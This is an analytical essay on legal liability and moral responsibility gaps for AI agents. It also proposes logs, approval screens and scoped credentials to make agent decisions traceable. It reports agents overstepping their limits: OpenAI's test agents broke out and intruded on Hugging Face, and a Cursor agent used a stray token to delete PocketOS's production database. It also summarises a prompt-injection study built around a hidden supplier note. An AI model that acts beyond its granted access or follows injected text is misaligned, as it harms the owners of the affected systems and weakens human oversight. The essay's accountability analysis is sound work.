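Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might do this. By the fall of 2026, AI companies had disclosed several more such incidents, including intrusions into government websites.

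Kajunju argues persuasively that companies now know about the risk. But knowing that agents sometimes break out of tests is different from knowing that one is inside a particular company's servers. Similarly, the insurer that knows a tenth of its denials are wrong does not know which ones. A company that repeated OpenAI's test with the same weak controls would look reckless, but the statute requires intentional access. A prosecutor could rely on willful blindness only with evidence that someone had suspected the intrusion and avoided confirming it.

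### Claims that do not need intent

Whether a company can escape liability by claiming that the AI acted on its own depends more on whether the law requires proof of intent or of carelessness than on whether the case is criminal or civil. The federal hacking statute, for example, also allows civil lawsuits, and a victim who sues under it may have the same trouble proving intent as a prosecutor would.

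Hugging Face could claim negligence without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack it. It could point to the missing monitors, the warning in May and the decision to restart the tests in July, and argue that a careful company would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could reply that it had tested its isolated environment beforehand and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

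Hugging Face may have little interest in bringing that case. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote in OpenAI's July announcement that his company was grateful for the collaboration, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a program for cybersecurity defenders. If the party with the strongest legal claim against an AI company is also its business partner, a court might never hear the evidence.

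Ohm told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could all apply. But he expected years of confusing court decisions and said clear legislation would be better. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule might not cover the Hugging Face break-in unless a court counted Hugging Face as critical infrastructure.

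Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, stated the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill he announced the day before was narrower. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

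Recklessness is a better standard than intent for these incidents, because an investigator can look for warnings that a company received and ignored. But that standard would not cover a company that was only careless. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular might well be an example of carelessness, since neither company knew that the machines were online.

Bailey was not sure that rewriting the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to apply to any technology. Two other Republicans at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, objected more broadly, stressing that the US had to keep up with China in AI. Their argument is about how heavily the law should burden AI developers in general, and it does not show that the victims of a break-in should bear the losses.

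### California's one-sentence rule

California has banned the defense that Air Canada tried. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It forbids them to argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The law was a precaution, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had won with this defense and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which supported the bill, argued that victims could not wait decades for courts to settle the question.

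Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the bill's aim but feared that courts might read it as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Defendants might then be unable to use such evidence to show that they had not caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove their whole case and that defendants could still present evidence against it. The enacted law expressly protects evidence on all three points.

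If a California patient sued the insurer over a wrongful denial, the law would affect the insurer's arguments as follows.

| The insurer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent denied the claim on its own | Forbidden |
| The patient's health would have worsened even with the drug | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would treat a missing record as proof | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
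| The vendor sold the insurer a faulty model | Allowed, as evidence about another party's fault |

A defendant barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself could recover much of that defense by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Both arguments often describe the same event, but the second raises questions about what the insurer tested and what warnings it received. A defendant that did no testing will find it harder to argue convincingly that the act was unforeseeable, so the law does push the dispute toward what people did.

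The law also doesn't stop companies from blaming one another or individual people. An insurer that cannot blame its AI agent has more reason to blame the vendor, and the vendor has more reason to blame the nurse who approved the denial. The rule therefore rules out blaming the machine but doesn't make blame more likely to reach the person who had the most control.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, acknowledged that the law does not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. If a claim requires knowledge or intent, the plaintiff must still find someone who had it. The law is part of California's Civil Code and refers to plaintiffs, so it does not solve the problem of intent in criminal cases either.

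### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, in an early attempt to use AB 316 in court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computer systems without permission, and is not seeking money.

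OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious. By early October, the case had not moved beyond accusation and denial.

LASST relies on California's hacking law. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something else to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The complaint also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from using the defense that its agents did the hacking. It argues that OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI, so no other firm shares the responsibility.

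The words about causing access help LASST, because OpenAI launched the agents and gave them their task. The word "knowingly" is a much bigger obstacle, and AB 316 does not remove it. OpenAI can accept responsibility for its agents and still deny knowing they were in Hugging Face's systems. That denial concerns what people knew, so AB 316 does not forbid it.

LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since a team saw forbidden internet access in May. But that was weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI says it did not link its agents to it until July 20. LASST would have to persuade the court that knowing about the agents' earlier behavior is enough, or find documents showing that someone knew more.

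OpenAI could also argue that AB 316 does not apply to a lawsuit by an advocacy group like LASST. The law bars a defendant from claiming that AI autonomously harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. Hugging Face would not face that objection if it sued.

LASST's request for a court order may matter more than its claim about what OpenAI knew in July. If the court granted the order and OpenAI's agents broke into another company, the judge could ask whether OpenAI had done enough to comply. OpenAI could no longer say that nobody had told it to prevent such a break-in.

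## Whether anyone is culpable when a gap has been designed

Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is to blame when a machine does harm that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A court can avoid the question by making a company pay regardless of fault. But victims often want to know who wronged them, and it would be unjust to punish people who did nothing wrong.

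### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagined an elevator that learns from a building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias did not think people would give up such machines, so he wanted moral and legal ways of dealing with the gap.

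Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom we should put on trial. Together, the two papers make the following argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
2. The people who built the machine could not predict or control its decision, because it learns from experience.
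3. The person who sent it out did not control its decision either.
4. The machine is not to blame, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. Therefore, nobody is to blame.

Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to be held responsible themselves.

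Both writers allowed large exceptions. Sparrow accepted that a commander remains responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, like an artillery shell that may land off target. His argument concerns future machines that choose their own targets in a much fuller sense. Matthias conceded that the elevator company might be to blame for selling its product without a proper warning.

The insurer's agent is closer to the artillery shell than to the child soldier. Most language models also stop learning once their developers release them, so the insurer could test its agent on old claims and get a good idea of how it will behave. The machine alone is therefore a poor excuse for the executives. A better one may come from the way the company has divided knowledge and control among its staff and suppliers.

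### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has concentrated on blame and neglected other kinds of responsibility that can be lost. They also point out that bureaucracies can produce responsibility gaps without machine learning.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone involved in a wrongful denial has a genuine excuse |
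| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The nurse cannot tell a patient why she approved the denial |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain decisions to a body that can judge them | A state hires the insurer to run a public health plan, and its officials cannot explain the denials |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfill it | A manager sincerely believes that wrongful denials are the vendor's concern |

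Public agencies have a particular problem because software moves discretion from caseworkers, who meet citizens, to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies that do not answer to voters.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If a law made the insurer compensate every patient regardless of fault, the nurse still could not explain her decisions, and the manager might still think that preventing errors was someone else's job. Someone who arranges for nobody to check the agent's denials creates a gap in active responsibility immediately, even before the agent makes a mistake.

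### Whether the gap is rare or harmless

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the premise that the person who sends out the machine has no control. A commander may not control whom an autonomous weapon attacks, but does control whether people face the risk of a mistaken attack. On Himmelreich's definition, you control an outcome if there is an order you could give, and the outcome would occur if you gave it but not if you didn't. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky coincidence does not count as control.

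Suppose each of the agent's denials has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If it denies 500 patients, the chance that it wrongs at least one is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, though the executives cannot say which one. Matthias dismissed such statistics because a good average does not rule out a particular error. Himmelreich's view is more convincing here, since we would not excuse a company that polluted a river just because it could not name the people who would fall ill.

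Under Himmelreich's definition, however, if human clerks would also have denied some valid claims, the executives do not control whether *some* patient is wronged, since that would happen anyway. They control only something more specific, such as whether there are far more wrongful denials than clerks would have produced. Himmelreich also limits his claim to people who can really choose whether to deploy the machine, so it applies to the executives but not to the nurse. He sets aside the question of knowledge, though knowledge is what an executive who wants deniability is most likely to avoid.

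In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She could not predict or control what it did, but she is plainly to blame for her negligence. A machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness or malice, so a gap can arise only when everyone has taken due care. Gaps therefore do not encourage carelessness, because careless people still deserve blame.

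Königs also answers Sparrow's concern about war. If the point of having someone responsible is to show respect for the enemy, a country can show it in other ways, and the best way may be to use whichever weapon kills the fewest civilians.

However, Königs has his engineer work alone to set aside the problem of many hands, although he expects some of his conclusions to carry over. In a company, people can divide up what they are careful about as well as the work. The integrator may be careful about costs and the nurse about her caseload, while nobody checks for missing records because it is nobody's job. Königs gives good reason to think that a lone operator cannot avoid blame by pointing to a machine, but people in a group might still avoid it by pointing to one another.

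Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Their dispute is mostly about words, because Königs had already written that if a gap is by definition a case where someone ought to be responsible, he would say that gaps do not exist.

According to Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Daniel Tigard thinks the whole debate is confused. He argues that there is no gap, because a person is responsible for any harm we can trace to them. When we can't trace a harm to a person, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are gaps. They argue that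 such harms are either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators.

Telling people that their anger is misplaced because it has no fitting target makes sense after a landslide, but it is much less satisfying when somebody has profited from making the harm hard to trace. An insurer could arrange for nobody to be a fitting target and then tell its patients that their anger was misplaced. Tigard's argument can avoid this result only if we can trace the harm back to whoever made the arrangement.

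### Gaps that spare people a tragic choice

Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome a gap. A doctor might be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Danaher calls such a choice tragic because even the best decision leaves the doctor with an obligation she has failed to meet. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the consequences. Handing it to another person mostly moves the burden, but handing it to a machine can reduce it. We get this benefit only if we accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

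Danaher says this is true only sometimes, and that some machines make the burden heavier. A hospital that has to write an explicit triage rule, for example, must face the choice before any patient arrives.

An insurer could use this argument too, by saying that money spent on one patient is not available for another. That fairly describes some decisions, such as whether to cover a very expensive drug that helps only a little. But when the agent denies a valid claim because a record is missing, the only obstacle is the cost of finding the record, so there is no tragic conflict. A hospital can also spare the nurse a painful decision and still count errors. It could let a machine choose between two patients, then check whether the machine had read their charts correctly.

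### Blame for arranging the gap

People choose the setting in which a machine operates, and someone might choose one because it will leave nobody to blame. In much of this debate, the machine and its setting are taken as given, and the question is who is to blame for what happened.

Holly Smith's 1983 philosophy paper *Culpable Ignorance*, which introduced the benighting act, helps with this case. In her example, a doctor damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen, because he has not read the medical journal that warned against it. He is doing his best when he treats the baby. If he is to blame, it is because he failed to read the journal earlier. Smith asks whether he is then to blame for the treatment as well, or only for not reading the journal.

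The same idea can apply to a person who arranges a gap:

1. If a person is to blame for causing ignorance or a lack of control, that ignorance or lack of control does not fully excuse the harm that follows.
2. Someone arranged a process so that nobody in it would know about certain harms or be able to prevent them.
3. That person could foresee harms of this kind and could have arranged the process differently at a reasonable cost.
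4. Therefore, that person is to blame for the arrangement, and perhaps for the harms too.

Smith's doctor kept only himself ignorant, whereas someone who designs a gap mainly keeps other people ignorant. This usually makes it easier to blame the designer. If you ask an unsuspecting friend to deliver a poisoned cake, the friend's innocence does nothing to reduce your guilt. Similarly, if an executive understands what the agent will do and only the nurse does not, the executive has the knowledge that blame requires, and we don't need Smith's argument. We need it when the executive has also arranged to stay ignorant. (Willful blindness is a narrower legal version of this idea.)

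Critics object to tracing blame to earlier acts because people often can't foresee where those acts will lead. For example, a doctor who skips a journal doesn't know which article he is missing. This objection is weaker when the person meant to stay ignorant, because someone who wants to avoid learning something usually has some idea of what it is.

### A planned, a foreseen and an accidental gap

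Suppose an executive expects the agent to deny many valid claims. He cancels the plan to check its denials, gives the nurse two minutes for each file and splits the technical work between two vendors so that neither sees the results. He tells a colleague that nothing will lead back to them. The executive is culpable, and his effort to avoid blame is one of the best reasons to think so. Every step of the argument applies to this planned gap, and Königs's point about malice leads to the same conclusion more directly.

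So someone is still culpable when a gap is planned, though the gap may still deflect blame because other people have to discover the plan. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the usual concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". A planned gap seems to be epistemic, because someone is to blame but outsiders cannot tell who. The nurse's case looks more like a control misalignment, because she has to answer for denials that she cannot realistically change.

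A foreseen gap is harder to judge. Here the executive realizes that nobody will be able to catch the agent's mistakes. She would prefer a proper check, but it would cost money and delay the launch, so she goes ahead without one. How much she is to blame depends on the cost of the check and the effects of the delay. If re-examining a hundred denials a month would have been enough, she exposed patients to a serious risk to save very little.

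But suppose a cyberattack had left thousands of patients waiting for approval, and the agent was the only way to clear the backlog. Launching it without a good check might then have been the best option for a few weeks. If she had still done nothing about the missing check a year later, the emergency would no longer excuse her. Never having wanted the gap reflects well on her character, but it does not reduce what she owes the patients.

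Nobody decides to create an accidental gap. It arises from separate changes, each with a decent reason, whose combined effect nobody sees. For example, a privacy officer shortens the time the company keeps its logs, the nurse's caseload grows after two colleagues leave, the purchasing department accepts a vendor's standard contract, and the integrator leaves out old records to save money.

The argument is weak in this case because none of these people could foresee the harm from their own small change. We can look further back for someone who should have examined the whole process or, if nobody had that job, for someone who should have created it. But with each step back, we are less likely to find someone who did something wrong and more likely to be judging with hindsight. So even if Petrin is right that true gaps in liability are rare, a gap in culpability may remain here.

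An accidental gap may not stay accidental for long. If a doctor warns a manager that nobody can catch the agent's errors, and the manager chooses to leave the process alone, the gap is now a foreseen one.

Companies can also look for gaps before they launch a system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which software designers compare how a system behaves with the roles of the people around it, identify possible responsibility gaps and write requirements to address them. In a user study, experts gave the resulting documents higher average ratings than those from an established method on six of seven measures. Most of the participants were students, and nobody has yet validated the method on an industrial project. If companies start using such methods routinely, a company that never looked for gaps will find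 it harder to claim that its own were accidental. The 20 questions from Nguyen and colleagues could serve a similar purpose.

### Whether blame should depend on what happened

Suppose executives at two insurers design the same responsibility gap around an AI agent that decides claims. One insurer's agent turns out to be extremely accurate and no patient suffers, while the other's denies 4,000 valid claims. Philosophers call this a problem of moral luck, because the executives made the same choice and the results differ only by chance.

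If blame depends on what people control, both executives deserve the same amount. But only one executive's patients were harmed, and he seems to owe them more than the other executive owes his. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman offers a way to accept both claims by distinguishing how much a person is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On this view, the executives are equally to blame, but one is to blame for more things.

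This seems right for planned gaps. If the design choice itself deserves blame, a regulator can act on it without waiting for a harm that the design may keep hidden. But without any harm, it is harder to show that the design was dangerous or that anyone expected it to be. In an accidental gap, nobody made a blameworthy choice, so no contributor should be blamed even if the result is terrible.

The harm also has to be of a kind the person could foresee. An executive who hid wrongful denials is not automatically to blame if the same agent later leaks medical records.

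### Whether the company can be to blame

Perhaps the insurer itself is to blame for an accidental gap, even if none of its staff are. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument relies on the fact that a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accept.

Suppose three of the insurer's managers must decide whether to launch the agent. They all agree that it should launch only if it is accurate enough, the nurse has time to check its work, and the appeals process will catch any remaining mistakes. Under company rules, they vote on each condition separately.

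| Manager | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Appeals catch the rest? | Would launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head of operations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of complaints | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the company's rule |

The insurer launches the agent even though every manager thinks it shouldn't. List and Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and controls what its members do about it. A large insurer plausibly meets all three conditions. It could have combined what its privacy officer, purchasing department and integrator each knew, which none of them could have done alone.

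Pettit thought that refusing to blame groups would leave a "deficit in the accounting books" (quoted in Himmelreich) and would give people a reason to form organizations that could do harm without any member having to answer for it.

The managers in this example still bear some blame, because any of them could have pointed out that the vote had produced a decision nobody believed in. The case for corporate culpability is more convincing when the conflicting judgments are spread across departments that never meet.

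A more practical objection is that blaming the company lets individuals off. The insurer pays a fine, its shareholders or customers bear the cost, and the executive who planned the gap keeps his bonus. List and Pettit reply that a group's responsibility does not replace that of its members, who may still be to blame for designing the group's procedures, going along with them or carrying out its decisions. This answers the objection in principle, but a prosecutor with limited time may pursue only the company because that is easier, so a planned gap can still benefit the person who planned it.

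Danaher reports that List has since suggested treating some AI systems like groups and giving them a form of responsibility too. Leibo and colleagues argue that a community can treat an AI as culpable without deciding whether it is conscious, which would avoid Sparrow's requirement that a machine be able to suffer. Holding an AI culpable has some appeal when it has no known owner. But an insurer already has money and managers who can change the process, so holding its agent culpable would mostly give its executives something else to blame.

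### Taking responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that even if nobody is culpable for what an autonomous weapon does, a person could accept responsibility for it in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Sparrow worried that it would be unfair to punish a commander for a decision the commander did not control. Consent makes this less unfair, because the commander could have declined the job.

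Kiener (2022) argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it has happened, by declaring that they accept a duty to explain it, just as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. Kiener doubts that people can make themselves liable to blame and punishment in the same way. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that the people involved in medical AI share the duty to explain and voluntarily accept some responsibility for errors that are not strictly their fault.

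Kiener's more modest version is easier to defend. A promise can give a patient someone who will explain the denial, apologize and put it right, though it cannot make that person guilty of a fault they did not commit. Such a promise would close much of the gap in moral accountability, even if the gap in culpability remained.

A person who volunteers to take responsibility for an agent has to be able to see its error rate and stop the agent. A nurse who must accept responsibility to keep her job is not really volunteering, and an executive with no power over the agent would be a scapegoat, however well paid. The volunteer would also have a strong reason to ask for the error rate before launch, since they would have to explain it later.

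An executive who planned a gap is already to blame. If he announces after a scandal that he takes full responsibility, he is only admitting this, and he deserves none of the credit we might give someone who volunteered to take responsibility without being at fault.

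## Records, interfaces and permissions that make decisions traceable

Whether anyone can see what an AI agent is doing, and stop it, depends largely on what the company's systems record, what they show people before asking for approval, and what the agent's accounts allow it to do.

Researchers often discuss this as "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments endorsed the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

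### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, however much software separates the people from the result. A system can fail this condition even if it usually gets the right answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Because snow appeared in most of the wolf pictures, the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

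The insurer's agent has the same fault if it treats a missing record as proof that a patient never tried the cheaper drug. The insurer could check for this by taking claims in which the cheaper drug failed one year ago, changing the date to three years ago, and running them again. The policy sets no time limit, so if the decisions change, something other than the policy is affecting them.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example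 meets the condition, although everyone means well.

A system can meet both conditions and still do harm, but the person who controls it can't use it as an excuse. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because she wants an unlawful attack, controls it and is plainly culpable. The same is true of an executive who wants the agent to deny valid claims.

A company can turn these abstract conditions into practices an outsider could check. It can record who set each goal and granted each permission, tell people what the system will be led to do before they approve a goal, give each agent credentials tied to a principal, and test whether reviewers can actually overrule the system.

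### A log entry for one denied claim

Without a record of who set a goal, everyone involved can say that somebody else did. A manager can give an employee a spoken order and deny it later, but an AI agent needs instructions and an account, and software can store both with a name and a date. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Investigators would rarely have such a complete record of what an employee did over several days.

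A list of an agent's actions reveals little about the people behind the agent, though, so a useful log has to cover them too. In the case of the patient whose cheaper drug failed three years ago, the agent proposed denying the claim because it had received only two years of records. The insurer's log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cut payouts by 8%; set by the chief operating officer on January 5 | "The software decided how strict to be" |
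| Forecast | About 1,200 valid claims denied a year; the chief operating officer opened it on January 5 | "Nobody expected this to affect valid claims" |
| Agent and authority | Claims agent 7, with the vendor and model version; may propose denials but not issue them; authorized by the head of claims until June 30 | "We don't know whose agent did this" |
| Records supplied | Last two years only; the integrator requested the limit and the insurer's data manager approved it | "There was no earlier treatment to find" |
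| Rule applied | Cheaper drug must have failed first; no record found | "This was a judgment about the patient's whole case" |
| Agent's estimate | 62% chance that a doctor would overturn the denial | "Nothing marked this claim as doubtful" |
| Shown to the reviewer | The agent's summary, without the estimate or the full file | "The nurse had all the facts" |
| Review | Nurse's staff number; 1 minute 50 seconds; her 214th file that day | "A professional examined the claim carefully" |
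| Outcome | Reversed on appeal after 71 days; the head of claims opened the result | "We never heard that it was wrong" |

The entry doesn't prove that anyone is culpable. The data manager may have had a good reason to limit the records, and someone can open a forecast without reading it. But an investigator would know whom to ask and what information each person had. In the original example, establishing this would have taken months.

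A company can defeat such a log without deleting anything, by letting managers set goals through a shared account or by entering "system administrator" in the name field. The software should therefore not start an agent until a real person has signed for its goal. The agent should not write the entry itself. DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should not also be its only approver and auditor, and the same reasoning suggests keeping a copy of the log where the claims department cannot edit it.

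Some statutes already require automatic logs, though a company could keep one this detailed voluntarily. Executives would plausibly set goals more carefully if a log recorded their names, but so far there is no evidence for this.

### Telling people what a goal will do

The insurer can work out what effects the goal will have and show them to the executive before approval, to stop the executive from later claiming to have asked only for savings.

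Suppose the insurer runs the agent on last year's claims with the 8% goal and finds that it would deny 12,000 more claims. Doctors re-examine a random 400 of those denials and judge that 40, or 10%, were valid claims. At that rate, the agent would deny about 1,200 valid claims a year, or between roughly 850 and 1,550 allowing for sampling error. The approval screen could then read, "Under this goal, we will refuse to pay for treatment for about 1,200 patients a year who are entitled to it." The executive could still approve the goal, but couldn't honestly claim afterwards to have expected something else.

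Some evidence suggests that wording matters, since relabeling the goal dial "maximize cheating" reduced misuse. A newer experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whole approval screens for actions that look harmless on their own. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

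In one study, 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts organized around a plain statement of the consequence approved 24.2%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from about 20 points better than the log to 4 points worse. Stating the consequence did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen. People took about twice as long with the fuller screens as with the ordinary prompt, and they refused slightly more of the harmless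 requests.

These volunteers had nothing to gain from approving an unsafe request. The experiment measured whether people notice a problem, but an executive with a bonus at stake may notice it and go ahead anyway. The experiment also did not involve a goal that would govern thousands of later decisions. The forecast might not protect any patients from such an executive, but it would make the executive's knowledge much easier to prove.

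A bad forecast is worse than none because it gives the executive a better excuse. For example, the insurer could test the agent on easy claims, or describe the 1,200 patients as "a modest rise in appealable determinations". Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to its evidence and marking where evidence is missing. Even a system built in good faith will miss some problems. Their monitor, which traced where each file came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so about one in ten would never have reached the approval screen.

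### Credentials that tie an agent to a principal

The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer online, could stay anonymous because nothing connected the agent to a person. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to make that connection. It uses tokens, which are small digital files that an online service checks before granting access:

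- A user token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the person signs, links the other two. It can summarize the agent's goal, and it sets out what the agent may do and when that permission ends.

The design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password. In the insurer's case, the head of claims would sign a token allowing the agent to read medical records and propose denials until June 30. If the agent tried to send a denial letter itself, the mail system would block it, however the agent had interpreted its instructions. The head of claims could not deny having authorized the agent, but could use the token to prove the limits of that authorization.

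Tracing a decision requires identifying the specific instance of a model, such as a single chat session, because two instances of the same model can behave very differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID and linking each agent's ID to those of any agents it creates. An investigator could then follow a chain of sub-agents back to the first one. The IDs have to be hard to fake, or an attacker could attach a respectable company's ID to their own agent.

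*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and a legal identity to a car's license plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when someone had a legitimate need for it, such as a lawsuit.

Existing systems fall well short of this. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that use unmodified OAuth for agents often either let the agent reuse its user's token, so a service can't tell the two apart, or give the agent a key with far too much access. Permissions should shrink each time an agent passes work to another, but in April 2026 no widely used type of token carried a verifiable record of the whole chain of handoffs. By November, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) could list several designs that address parts of this problem, including tokens that prevent an agent from passing on more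 authority than it received.

The technical problem looks solvable, but there is little evidence from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to tell whether such systems would be practical at scale. These systems also can't determine whether an agent did what its principal wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that an agent can respect every permission and still go beyond its task, and that agents often look for another route after a refusal.

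### PocketOS and the token that could delete everything

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The next day, its founder described the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

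The agent needed a token to do that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it, using a single command that Railway's system carried out without requiring confirmation. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

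PocketOS had written rules meant to prevent this. The rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule arguably didn't cover it. Lists of prohibited actions tend to have such gaps. Crane concluded that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A token without permission to delete would have stopped the agent even if nobody had written a rule.

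Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have created a safer token. He wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway replied that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both may be partly right. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or project, but he mentions permissions limited to particular operations only in a separate system for outside apps. A token restricted to one project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's data.

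Railway later recovered the database, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway also changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. This makes the agent's environment safer without improving the agent itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest a similar approach when they propose separate lanes for automated cars.

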